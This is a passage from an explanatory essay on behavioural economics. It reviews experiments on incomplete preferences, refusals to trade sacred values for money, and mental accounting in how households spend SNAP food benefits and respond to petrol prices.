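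Cettolin and Riedl point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015) that this interpretation assumes a link between having no ranking and wanting to keep one's options open. That assumption is open to doubt because someone with a complete ranking might also pay to wait if they expected their need for cash to change within the week.

In one experiment, subjects picked red or black as their winning colour and then made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls each. Drawing the winning colour paid €15. Subjects knew the mix in Urn A, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over the 21 choices. Urn B kept the same mix throughout, and only a colleague outside the experiment knew what it was. Subjects could also tick "I am indifferent", in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

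Urn A gets steadily better or worse down the list while Urn B stays the same, so a person who gives Urn B a definite value can be indifferent at most once. Someone who is sure only that Urn B's chance of paying lies between 32% and 58% can't rank the urns when Urn A's chance is 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% or 55%, and might tick the box all five times. About half of the subjects ticked it more than once.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because hardly anyone ticked the box repeatedly when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment. They also considered whether several rows might feel like ties because subjects barely noticed the difference between, say, a 45% and a 50% chance. A separate task with lotteries showed that subjects were too sensitive to such differences for this to explain the results.

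Some people may like letting chance decide. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), claims more narrowly that the pattern conflicts with complete preferences combined with certainty independence. This condition holds that mixing two options with the same sure outcome in the same proportion doesn't change which of them a person prefers. Someone who violates it can have complete preferences and still prefer the coin flip to both urns.

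A later experiment therefore tested whether people would pay a little for the coin flip. A person who merely can't rank the urns has no reason to pay, because the flip is no better than picking either one. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of the subjects who repeatedly used the flip were never willing to pay for it, while about a third always were. If these proportions also held in the original experiment, only about a quarter of all subjects behaved as people with incomplete preferences would.

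### Answering "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, directly asked 639 online participants to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 and $2 in those cases. Participants compared each of these with 25 gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know.

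To give participants a reason to answer carefully, the economists told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm would ignore every comparison they marked "I don't know". Participants therefore had reason to report any definite preference, and to mark "I don't know" rather than guess when they had none.

Although 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave this answer did so 3.3 times out of 50 on average, and nobody did so more than 17 times. Participants also seem to have understood the difference between a tie and a missing preference. When the experiment paired a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "I don't know". In the other comparisons, the gambles they couldn't rank had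 less similar payoffs than the ones they called equal.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps in people's rankings come mostly from unsettled attitudes to risk, rather than from not knowing how likely a verb was. Among participants who were certain of their estimate of that likelihood, 36% still left something unranked, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants the exact odds, the share was 37%. In Cettolin and Riedl's control, by contrast, known odds almost eliminated repeated use of the coin flip. The format may explain the difference, since a list that changes in small, regular steps makes it easy to settle on a single switching point.

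All participants also made the same comparisons in a version that required them to pick one gamble. In 14% of cases where they had stated a strict preference, they picked the other gamble. Reversals were more frequent on comparisons that other people more often left unranked, with correlations of about 0.8. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals reveal gaps in preferences that people are unaware of, and on that reading 98% of participants have incomplete preferences.

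This figure is weak evidence that people lack a complete ranking. Each participant stated a strict preference in about 45 comparisons, so someone with a complete ranking who slipped on only one in twenty would still have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. The correlations don't rule out slips either, because people probably make more of them on difficult comparisons. The 39% who volunteered that they didn't know are better evidence.

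Forcing people to choose seems to make their choices less coherent. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of forced choices, but only 1.7% of strict preferences when participants could decline to rank (3.3% if violations involving reported ties also count). But most of the violations under forced choice involved only gambles that the same person had ranked strictly when allowed to decline.

### Paying to postpone

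Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked people to choose between headsets, which people compare on several features, instead of gambles. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews and analysed the choices of 282 subjects. The five headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that were hard to weigh up. For example, the only wireless one came from a less familiar brand. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

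At the end, the computer picked one menu for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the chosen headset. A winner who had postponed choosing from that menu lost £1 of a £7 payment in the earlier experiment, or 50p of £8 in the later one. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. An indifferent subject would do best to pick any headset and stick with it.

Of the subjects who could postpone, 35% did so at least once, and this group postponed at about 12 of the 26 menus on average. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared a complete ranking with an incomplete model, in which a person chooses a headset only if they prefer it to all the others and otherwise postpones. The incomplete model came closer to the behaviour of 81% of those who postponed, and fitted 30% of them perfectly. Coming closer than a complete ranking is a rather weak test, because a complete ranking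 predicts that nobody will ever pay to postpone.

Subjects who were free to postpone also contradicted themselves less. The actual choices of 71% of them contained no circles or reversals, compared with 57% in the group that had to choose. Part of this gap arises because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict an earlier one. Simulated people who chose at random from the same menus avoided circles and reversals about 10% of the time when they could postpone, and almost never when they had to choose. Subtracting these rates shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4.

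A personality questionnaire provides stronger support for the idea that forced choices make people invent rankings they don't have. If so, indecisive people should gain most from being able to postpone. Among the most indecisive third of subjects, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could postpone. For the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. However, indecisive people also gain most from making fewer choices, which could also explain the difference.

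### Unsure, unwilling or unable to rank

People may also decline to rank options to avoid the effort. In the headset experiments, someone who postponed at every menu eventually had to think about only one of them, and risked at most £1. Eight subjects postponed at every menu or at all but one or two. The earlier experiment also included menus with a single headset, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people who postponed even there. Those menus offered nothing to compare, so a missing ranking can't explain why people postponed. The 35% figure therefore excludes the clearest cases of postponing for another reason, but it probably includes less clear ones.

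Some evidence suggests that laziness is not the main reason people postpone a choice or say "I don't know". Subjects were no more likely to postpone when a menu held five headsets than when it held two, although five take longer to compare. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, "I don't know" was the slowest answer, at 10.5 seconds on average compared with 8.8 for a strict preference. This difference was not quite statistically significant, but people rushing through the task would have given "I don't know" faster than a strict preference.

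It is harder to rule out that people have a ranking but haven't worked it out yet. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 further participants gambles with hidden payoffs. When both gambles paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and different unknown amounts if it was, 36% answered that they didn't know. About half gave that answer when the payoffs were long algebraic expressions. Many of these people would presumably have ranked the gambles at once if they had seen the amounts in dollars, so people give this answer when they lack information as well as when they lack a preference.

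The headset choices suggest that some people form a ranking as they go along. Among subjects who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, even though they received no new information. Thinking about the headsets may have filled gaps in their preferences or helped them discover preferences they already had. But postponing did not become less common over the session, so practice doesn't seem to have filled every gap.

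Subjects in the earlier headset experiment knew that they could try the headsets on before their final choice, which gave them an extra reason to wait. Subjects in the later one could not try them on, and they postponed about as often. If people postponed mainly to get more information, subjects in the earlier experiment should have postponed more often. But postponing cost twice as much in that experiment, which may have offset the extra reason to wait.

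Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences also depend on whether subjects lose anything by admitting to them. In experiments from the 1980s that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10% of subjects showed indecision when the experimenter chose on behalf of anyone who answered "I do not know". In a 2015 study, 87% reported being unsure at least once. Those subjects still had to name a point at which they would switch between the options, and the experimenter paid them according to that point, so saying they were unsure did not affect their payment.

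## Surveys and cash offers for things people refuse to sell

Few people take offence at a question about headsets or gambles, but many do when asked what they would charge for a vote, a child or a share of a holy city, and they refuse to name a sum. These refusals could be evidence of incompatible margins, meaning that the person won't swap the two goods at any rate. But someone who turns down every offer an experimenter can afford might accept a larger one, and someone who refuses in front of the neighbours might accept in private.

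### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Psychologists call a value sacred if a moral community treats it as infinitely important and so refuses to compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, usually money. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a surgeon with one liver has to choose between two patients. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues add in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) that the definition covers what a community professes, and that its members' choices may contradict this.

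Researchers asked students from political groups on American campuses to judge five routine purchases, such as food and legal services, and nine that the researchers expected most people to find taboo, such as votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point index of moral outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians barely objected to either kind, while socialists found even the routine ones more offensive than the other groups did.

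In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. In both versions, he decided either quickly and easily or after much time and thought. The table shows how much outrage readers felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

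| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: average over both choices | 4.37 | 3.18 |

In the first row, Johnny lives and the hospital pays the same sum whether or not Robert had to think about the decision, but outrage is more than twice as high if he did. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with Raz's idea that putting a price on a friendship is incompatible with being a friend. On their account, comparing a sacred value with money damages that value, so people judge Robert more harshly the longer he spends comparing.

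Readers could also be treating Robert's hesitation as information. People usually hesitate when two options seem close, so a director who agonises over choosing between a child's life and $1 million apparently finds them nearly equal, while one who decides at once does not. When the choice is between two boys' lives, which ought to be close in value, a quick decision suggests that he doesn't care much about one of them. Someone who believed that everybody has an exchange rate between lives and money could therefore give the same ratings, condemning Robert for putting a low value on a life. The experiment is good evidence of a social norm against visibly weighing lives against money, but the readers gave up nothing themselves, and their ratings don't show what they would do in Robert's place.

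### Peace deals with money attached

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza about hypothetical peace deals. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises in these deals, but only some ruled them out however much their people would gain. Ginges and colleagues call those who did so moral absolutists.

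Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a concession by the other side on something it held sacred. Each sample considered two deals, and the table shows one of them.

| Sample | Absolutists | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | 46% | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
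| 535 refugees | about 80% | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| 719 students | 54% | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

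Participants who weren't absolutists reacted to the material benefit as an economist would expect, with less anger and less support for violent opposition. Among absolutists, both rose, and the pattern appeared in all three samples. The rise was unlikely to be due to chance (one-tailed p-values for settlers and students were all about 0.0065 or lower), but Ginges and colleagues report it in graphs and significance tests rather than as a percentage, so it is harder to say how much it would matter in a referendum.

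Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut by about half the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters. The concessions didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so greater hopes of peace can't explain why opposition fell.

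### Why a rise is harder to explain than a refusal

A single utility function can account for a flat refusal. Suppose that giving up the land lowers a settler's utility by 1,000 and the money raises it by 10. The deal then changes the settler's utility by −1,000 without the money and by −990 with it, so the settler rejects both versions but should mind the paid one slightly less. If the settler minds the paid version more, adding the money must have lowered utility, which is impossible if utility always rises with money.

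The rival models from the first section don't predict the rise either. Both deals give up the same land, so someone with a lexicographic ranking would prefer the one that adds money. A self-imposed limit forbids both deals and doesn't rank them. For someone with incomplete preferences, the paid deal is better under every weight they might give to land. All these models assume that extra money is welcome, and the experiment casts more doubt on that assumption than on the single scale.

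A scalar model can account for this result, as it did for the refusal to sell a friend, if the payment changes what the deal means. A settler may see giving up land for peace as a painful compromise, but giving it up for $1 billion a year as a sale. Suppose that making a sale lowers the settler's utility by 50. The paid deal then scores −1,000 + 10 − 50 = −1,040, which is worse than the unpaid one.

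If the 50 stays fixed, this repair predicts that opposition will jump with the first dollar and then fall as the sum grows, until a payment worth more than 50 makes the paid deal less objectionable than the unpaid one. If the insult grows faster than the benefit, larger sums should always provoke more opposition. Ginges and colleagues expected stronger incentives to backfire more, but they attached only one sum to each deal, so their data can't distinguish these patterns. The sale explanation also fits two of their six deals less well, because the added benefit in those two was a life in peace and prosperity, which is harder to see as a bribe.

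A generous payment might also make people suspicious. Someone who hears that the other side will pay $10 billion may conclude that the concession is worth more than they had thought. But the participants who weren't absolutists saw the same sums and softened their opposition, so anyone who favours this explanation would have to say why only absolutists became suspicious.

### Personal statements at auction

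The money offered in these surveys was hypothetical. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) therefore paid people to disavow their own statements. Their 43 participants, 32 of them in a brain scanner, read 62 pairs of opposite statements, from "You are a Coke drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", and picked the one in each pair that was true of them. Afterwards they could offer to sell any answer for a price between $1 and $100. Two ten-sided dice then set an offer, and if it was above the price, the participant received that amount and signed the opposite statement. They had to sign a false description of themselves, but did not have to act on it. They could also refuse to put any answer up for sale, and Berns and colleagues counted those answers as sacred.

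On average, participants put a price on 59% of their answers, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. Most prices were $1. The answers they kept out of the auction, which were classed as sacred, mostly concerned the sanctity of human life, especially children's. When participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, 96% of the sacred answers were the same. Participants said they had decided by right and wrong for 73% of the sacred answers and 28% of the others.

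The auction was a weak test of absolute refusal because participants stood to gain so little. Each was paid the average over all 62 answers, so if unsold answers counted as zero, an answer sold for the maximum of $100 added only about $1.60. Berns and colleagues acknowledge the low stakes but reply that few people named prices near $100, so a higher limit would have made little difference. This doesn't follow, because even if few participants wanted between $80 and $100 for an answer, those who kept it out of the auction might still have accepted $10,000.

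The scans came from the start of the session, when participants read the statements one at a time and did not yet know about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to moral judgement, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps retrieve rules. Statements they later priced produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex that earlier work had linked to calculating utility. The orbitofrontal cortex, where other researchers have looked for a common currency, showed no difference. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules about right and wrong instead of calculating costs and benefits.

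Even if this is correct, a utility function could still describe the decisions, since someone may work out once that selling their vote is never worth it, store the conclusion as a rule and retrieve it later. The interpretation of the regions is also somewhat circular. Berns and colleagues identified the temporoparietal junction as a moral region in these participants by comparing answers they attributed to right and wrong with answers they attributed to costs and benefits. The first group contained most of the sacred answers, so we would expect the region to respond to sacred statements too.

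For *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) scanned 30 men in Barcelona who supported a militant Islamist group, while the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. Regions associated with calculating costs were less active when the men rated sacred causes. The men had far stronger commitments than the participants in the auction, but the lower activity might also come from answering an easy question quickly. Their ratings for sacred causes averaged 6.59 out of 7, so they can't have found many of those ratings difficult.

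### Refusals that bend

The psychologist Jonathan Baron calls values protected if people say they would not trade them for any benefit. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as felling an old-growth forest or electing a politician who has made racist comments. The students called 57% of these unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each one. They thought of one in about half of cases, but withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute judgements. In a later online experiment, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for acts that participants had tried to justify and hardly changed for the others.

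Some of these refusals were therefore overstatements that brief thought could correct. But many of the students who had just described a sufficient benefit kept the absolute judgement. They may have thought the benefit was too far-fetched to matter, or been defending a rule worth keeping despite conceivable exceptions.

When two protected values conflicted, people traded one against the other much as they traded ordinary values. Baron and Leshner asked participants to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. In two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, participants did not consider either cut immoral. This would be impossible if each value were an absolute limit on outcomes, because either cut would then break a limit.

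Protected values often seem to limit what a person does rather than what happens. Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value for forests tend to say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any tree. Such people are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. Person B's floor of 50 family hours is different, because B doesn't care who secures the hours. As with Sen's last apple, a utility function can represent a limit on one's own acts only if the description of each option includes who acts.

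Baron and Leshner also found that people expressed fewer protected values when the harm was small or unlikely. This is a problem for models that give such a value infinite utility, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. People who say that no sum is worth a life still risk their own by crossing a road to collect a cheque. If someone who maximises expected utility accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a loss for $10, they can't value avoiding that loss at more than about $10 million. But people might instead follow a rule of ignoring risks below some level, in which case the calculation would assign them a price that they don't have.

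A larger study of legal payments to kidney donors found that some respondents would give up their objection for a large enough gain, while others would not. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) described one of eight possible systems to each of 2,666 US residents. Donors would receive $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or another form, from a public agency or from the patient. Respondents compared the system with the current ban on payment, assuming five different increases in the number of transplants.

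On average, 57% supported payment even if it brought no extra transplants, and about 70% supported it if every patient would get a kidney. 46% were in favour however many extra transplants it brought, 21% were always against, and about 18% switched from opposition to support once the gain was large enough. The size of the payment made no difference, but support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient had to pay, mainly because respondents thought this unfair to patients who couldn't.

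The respondents who switched did so because of the lives saved, not the money. A law that allows such payments may offend human dignity, but it also saves patients, so they could see the choice as tragic rather than taboo. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. Similarly, the absolutists in the peace surveys softened when the other side gave up something sacred and hardened when it offered money.

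The answers of the 21% who never switched can also be explained without an absolute limit. Elias and colleagues propose a simple model in which the current system scores 0 and a paid system scores P + rQ, where P is the respondent's attitude to the payment itself, Q is the increase in transplants, and r is the weight on each extra one. Suppose Q is measured as the additional percentage of demand met. A respondent with P = −10 and r = 0.2 switches when Q passes 50. With P = −50 and the same r, the respondent would switch only when Q passed 250, but Q can't exceed 100. This respondent opposes payment in every possible case, yet still trades the objection to payment against transplants at a constant rate.

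### A limit, a price or a signal of loyalty

People may refuse an offer because they would not sell at any price, because nobody has offered enough, or because they want to show others where their loyalty lies. How they respond to a change in the offer would depend on which reason applies.

| Change | Absolute limit | Very high price | Signal of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger sum | Refuses | Accepts at some point | Refuses while others are watching |
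| The same sum, offered in secret | Refuses | Refuses | May accept |
| A smaller chance of harm | Refuses, or accepts below a fixed chance | Accepts for a smaller sum | Depends on how accepting would look |

Larger sums alone can't establish a limit, but an experimenter can learn more by offering money for a small chance of harm, which makes even a very high price affordable to test. Someone with a price of $10 million should accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of the harm for about $100, and twice that chance for $200. Someone whose rule merely ignores very small risks will accept the same maximum chance for $100, $200 or $2,000. The test is therefore whether the highest acceptable risk rises with the payment. It should not rise under a fixed limit, and if the person does have a price, it may not rise proportionally because people often misjudge small probabilities.

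Several findings fit the idea of a loyalty signal. What people refuse to sell depends on their political group. *Omission and Compromise* (Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a convenience sample of 224 Italians, left-wing participants were more willing than others to neglect norms of loyalty, authority and purity for money. In Tetlock and colleagues' first experiment, mainstream liberal and conservative students were more willing to volunteer against a proposal to auction adoption rights if they had just considered the taboo purchases. Their willingness averaged about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4 among those asked to volunteer first. The students may have felt compromised by their thoughts and wanted to prove their allegiance, but the list of purchases could also have persuaded them that such proposals were a real threat.

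Group differences are weak evidence of signalling, since people also learn sincere convictions from their groups. A better test is to change who is watching. Elias and colleagues came close with an anonymous survey in which respondents could gain money by letting the researchers donate to a foundation that supports payment for donors. Among those who had opposed payment at every level, 21% agreed to the donation, compared with 43% of the other respondents. Most firm opponents therefore gave up money for their view even though they were anonymous, which is evidence against their opposition being purely a public signal. The 21% who agreed evidently weren't willing to give up money for theirs.

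Tetlock and colleagues think that moral outrage also serves to convince people of their own worth, a kind of signal that privacy can't remove. Someone who refuses a secret offer to protect their self-image will act like a person with an absolute limit for as long as accepting would damage that image. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could first let people reaffirm the value in another way, such as giving time to its cause, and then make the secret offer. More people should now accept if refusing served their self-image, but not if they have an absolute limit.

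## Household spending records and separate mental budgets

Many households keep grocery money apart from the money for rent or petrol. If they maximised a single utility function over goods, they would have no reason to. A dollar buys the same things wherever it came from, so its source should not affect how a household spends it. Economists call this property fungibility. Richard Thaler proposed that people instead sort money into separate budgets by source or purpose, a habit known as mental accounting.

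### A $200 voucher

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, gives low-income American households a monthly benefit on a card that pays only for groceries. Suppose a household spends $350 of its own cash on groceries each month and then receives $200 in SNAP benefits. It could spend $550 on groceries. It could also keep spending $350, pay $200 of that with the card, and spend the $200 in cash it saves on anything else.

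A $200 cash gift would allow every combination of purchases that a $200 grocery voucher allows, plus some with less than $200 of groceries. If the household would spend $370 on groceries after the cash gift, its favourite combination is also available with the voucher, so it should spend $370 in that case too. The same holds for any household whose grocery spending after the cash gift would exceed the voucher's value.

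The argument assumes only that the household has a fixed ranking of combinations of groceries and other goods, with one clear favourite, so it applies to more than smooth utility functions. For example, a household that refuses to let its grocery spending fall below $300 should also treat the voucher as cash, because its minimum applies to the amount of food, regardless of who paid for it.

In this example from Microeconomic Insights' *How do American families spend food benefits?*, $200 in cash would in practice raise the household's grocery spending to about $370, but the voucher would raise it to about $450.

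### Half a million shoppers

The estimate for vouchers comes from Hastings and Shapiro's *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018). They obtained the purchase records of nearly half a million regular customers of an American grocery chain from February 2006 to December 2012, and used the method of payment to infer who was receiving SNAP. Their main sample was 24,456 households that went at least six months without using benefits and then used them for at least six months in a row.

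Households often join SNAP after losing income or having a child, and both events can change what they spend on food. Hastings and Shapiro isolated the effect of the benefits in three ways.

1. They followed each household before and after it joined. Once benefits of about $200 a month began, spending on eligible food rose by about $110, having hardly changed in the months before. Spending on the store's other products rose by about $5.
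2. They used the timing of exits. Officials often approve benefits for six months or a multiple of six, so many households leave SNAP when a period ends, even if nothing else has just changed. In the month after a six-month period ended, average benefits fell by about $12 more than in the following month, and food spending fell by $6 or $7 more.
3. They used two increases in benefits that Congress had legislated, which took effect in October 2008 and April 2009, and compared likely recipients with other customers. Food spending rose by about 53 cents for each extra dollar of benefits.

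All three methods gave an increase of 50 to 60 cents per voucher dollar. To estimate the effect of cash, Hastings and Shapiro studied how the same households responded when higher petrol prices left them with less of it. During the price rise of 2007, the monthly petrol spending of the quarter of households that bought the most petrol rose by almost $100, but they didn't noticeably cut their food spending. The estimated effect of a dollar of cash on food spending was close to zero, and the data ruled out an effect above about 10 cents. Earlier studies of low-income households had found 7 to 10 cents.

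Even if a household treated money as fungible, vouchers worth more than it wanted to spend on food would raise its food spending. But the result was almost the same, at 58 cents, among households whose food spending without SNAP exceeded their benefits by at least $100.

A more serious worry is that the records cover a single chain, and households might have moved their shopping there when they joined SNAP. In a separate national panel, recipients whose main retailer was a grocery chain gave it about 1 percentage point more of their food spending while on SNAP. The shift would have to be about 15 points to reconcile the results with fungibility. Earlier research was less clear, as two analyses of the same randomised experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether households treated food stamps like the cash that some recipients got instead.

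### Cheaper petrol

Suppose a driver needs 1,000 gallons of petrol a year and can buy either regular or premium. If both prices rise by 10 cents a gallon, the driver has $100 less for other things, whichever grade they buy. If money is fungible, losing $100 of income should have the same effect on the choice of grade, because it would leave the driver with exactly the same options.

Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, tested whether households treat money as fungible, using 10.5 million petrol purchases by 61,494 American households. Between January and June 2008, the price of petrol rose from $2.98 to $4.10 a gallon, which cost a typical household about $1,313 a year. Regular petrol's share of purchases rose from 80.2% to 81.6%. Judging by the difference between richer and poorer households, losing $1,313 of income should have raised that share by only 0.02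 percentage points. A rise of 1.4 points would have required an income loss of almost $100,000.

Later that year, a recession cut household incomes and petrol prices fell. Households then bought more of the expensive grades of petrol, even though they were poorer. They also did not switch to cheaper brands of milk or orange juice when petrol prices were high, as they might have done if those prices had made them more careful with money in general.

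Hastings and Shapiro estimated that drivers would have chosen a different grade of petrol in only 0.6% of transactions if they had treated petrol money like any other money. The evidence against fungibility is that households responded much more strongly to petrol prices than to income.

### A separate food budget

The voucher example shows what a separate budget does to a household's margins. Suppose the household has $2,150 a month in cash and maximises

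ln(groceries − 150) + 9 × ln(other goods)

with both amounts in dollars. This function reproduces the $350 of groceries without help and the $370 after a cash gift of $200. The last column of the table gives the household's margin, in dollars of other goods.

| | Groceries | Other goods | Value of one more dollar of groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | $350 | $1,800 | $1.00 |
| $200 in cash, or a voucher treated as cash | $370 | $1,980 | $1.00 |
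| $200 voucher, observed response | $450 | $1,900 | $0.70 |
| $200 voucher added to an unchanged food budget | $550 | $1,800 | $0.50 |

Market prices let the household exchange a dollar of groceries for a dollar of other goods. If it maximised this function without further limits, it would keep exchanging until it valued another dollar of groceries the same as another dollar of other goods. At $450 of groceries it stops before that point, although it would gain by spending less of its own cash on food and SNAP rules allow it to do so. The household behaves as if it had limited how much of its food budget it can spend on other things, so an economist who inferred its marginal valuation of groceries from market prices would be wrong.

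A strict limit would predict too much food spending, because a household that always added the whole voucher to its usual $350 would spend $550 rather than the observed $450. Hastings and Shapiro therefore use a softer limit. In their model, a household's food target is its usual share of cash income plus the whole voucher, and the household loses a fixed amount of utility for each dollar it spends below the target. This penalty has the same form as the one for Person B's missing family hours. In the example, a penalty equivalent to about 30 cents of other goods per missing dollar produces the $450. In the model fitted to the shoppers, a household would give up 0.84% of its monthly consumption to avoid falling another $100 below its target.

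Food budgets may look soft partly because the figure is an average across households. If 44% of such households spent $550 and the rest spent $370, the average would also be about $450, even though every household either kept a strict food budget or had none.

Hastings and Shapiro chose the size of the penalty to match the rise in food spending, so that match is no evidence for the model. But the model also predicts, without being fitted to do so, that recipients should look less hard for bargains on groceries than on other products, because a dollar saved on food is worth less to someone who feels bound to spend it on food anyway. The model predicts a 2.3% fall in bargain-hunting for groceries, and the share of cheap store brands in grocery purchases fell by 2.6%. For other products, that share hardly changed. Without a separate food budget, the model predicts a 0.6% fall in bargain-hunting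 for both groceries and other products.

Ten states provided another test in the first half of 2026, when they stopped SNAP benefits from paying for certain sweetened drinks. A household that spends enough of its own cash on groceries can use that cash for the drinks and its benefits for other food, so if money is fungible, its purchases should not change. *SNAP Eligible Products and Behavioral Demand* (2023), a working paper whose model includes mental accounting, had predicted that soda purchases would fall by 18% if soda became ineligible. Without mental accounting, it predicted no effect on households that spend enough of their own cash on groceries.

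Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare*, tracked about 15,000 SNAP households and found that barring the use of benefits for certain sugary drinks cut purchases of those drinks by 12.4%. The effect was much stronger among households that paid for more of their groceries with benefits. This is consistent with households budgeting benefits and cash separately, but some of them may have had too little cash to pay for the drinks themselves. Recipients also reported feeling more judged after the change, so embarrassment may have discouraged some of them from buying the drinks.

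### Why households might keep separate budgets

People may set budgets to control themselves. Someone who expects to overspend on treats can decide in advance how much to allow and then refuse to draw on other money. If this explanation is right, budgets should be strictest for tempting goods, and people who distrust their own restraint should use them most. Allcott and colleagues found that the effect of the drink restrictions did not differ significantly between people who thought they drank too many soft drinks and people who didn't. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the restrictions were imposed by the states rather than chosen by the drinkers.

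Impatience alone does not explain the response to vouchers. An impatient household might use up its benefits early in the month and so buy more food than it had planned. But when Hastings and Shapiro added impatience to their model without a separate mental budget, it still predicted only 15 cents of extra food spending per voucher dollar, because benefits were small relative to food spending.

Budgets may also save effort. In a news item from Brown University (2011), Hastings described them as rules of thumb and a "divide-and-conquer strategy". A household that has settled on a sum for food can compare groceries without weighing each item against shoes and bus fares. If households budget for this reason, they should abandon a budget when keeping to it becomes expensive. In the example, spending $450 on groceries instead of $370 is only as bad for the household as losing about $13 a month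 and spending the rest in the best way. Households might also rely less on the rule with practice. The response to benefits was slightly smaller when households rejoined SNAP than when they first joined, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A third possibility is that the household has several decision-makers with different aims. One adult may hold the SNAP card and care most about meals, while another earns the wages and would rather spend on the car. If the voucher gives the first adult more say, food spending will rise by more than it would after a pay rise for the second. The household's purchases could then fit no single utility function even if each adult had one, because the balance between the adults shifts with who receives the money. If this explained the results, households with one adult should treat vouchers as cash. But Hastings and Shapiro found that food spending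 in these households rose by 58 cents per voucher dollar, compared with about 1 cent per dollar of cash. The petrol results were also similar in such households, so disagreement between adults is unlikely to be the main cause of either finding.

Hastings and Shapiro compared a separate petrol budget with two other psychological explanations for drivers' switch to regular. Drivers might experience an unexpectedly high price as a loss, or an unusual price might draw their attention away from quality. Both effects should fade as drivers get used to the new price, but the switch lasted for several months. A model with a separate budget fitted the records better. The other two fitted almost perfectly once the economists assumed that drivers' expectations never adapt and that their response grows steadily with the size of the change, so the records don't show which mechanism is at work.

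Incomplete preferences could also allow for mental accounting. If a household has no settled ranking of $370 and $450 of groceries, it can choose between them based on how the money is labelled without going against any preference. If so, the source of money should matter less to households with firm views about how much food they need.

### One utility function behind the budget

GARP, the consistency test from the budget experiments, would not detect that households respond differently to cash and a voucher. A dollar buys the same goods in both cases, so a utility function that adds up everything the household buys fits both choices by rating them equally. Indifference cannot explain why households consistently choose more food when they receive a voucher, but the case against fungibility does assume that households prefer one affordable combination of goods to all others.

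A household that follows a budget rule may also be maximising a single utility function. If rethinking the food budget every month is more trouble than $13 is worth, the household does best to keep its rule once that trouble is counted. A strict budget may also help someone who would waste loose cash come closer to their own goals. The model that Hastings and Shapiro fitted to voucher spending has a single objective for each period, which includes a penalty for missing the food target. Unlike the textbook utility function, this objective depends on the source of the money as well as the goods.

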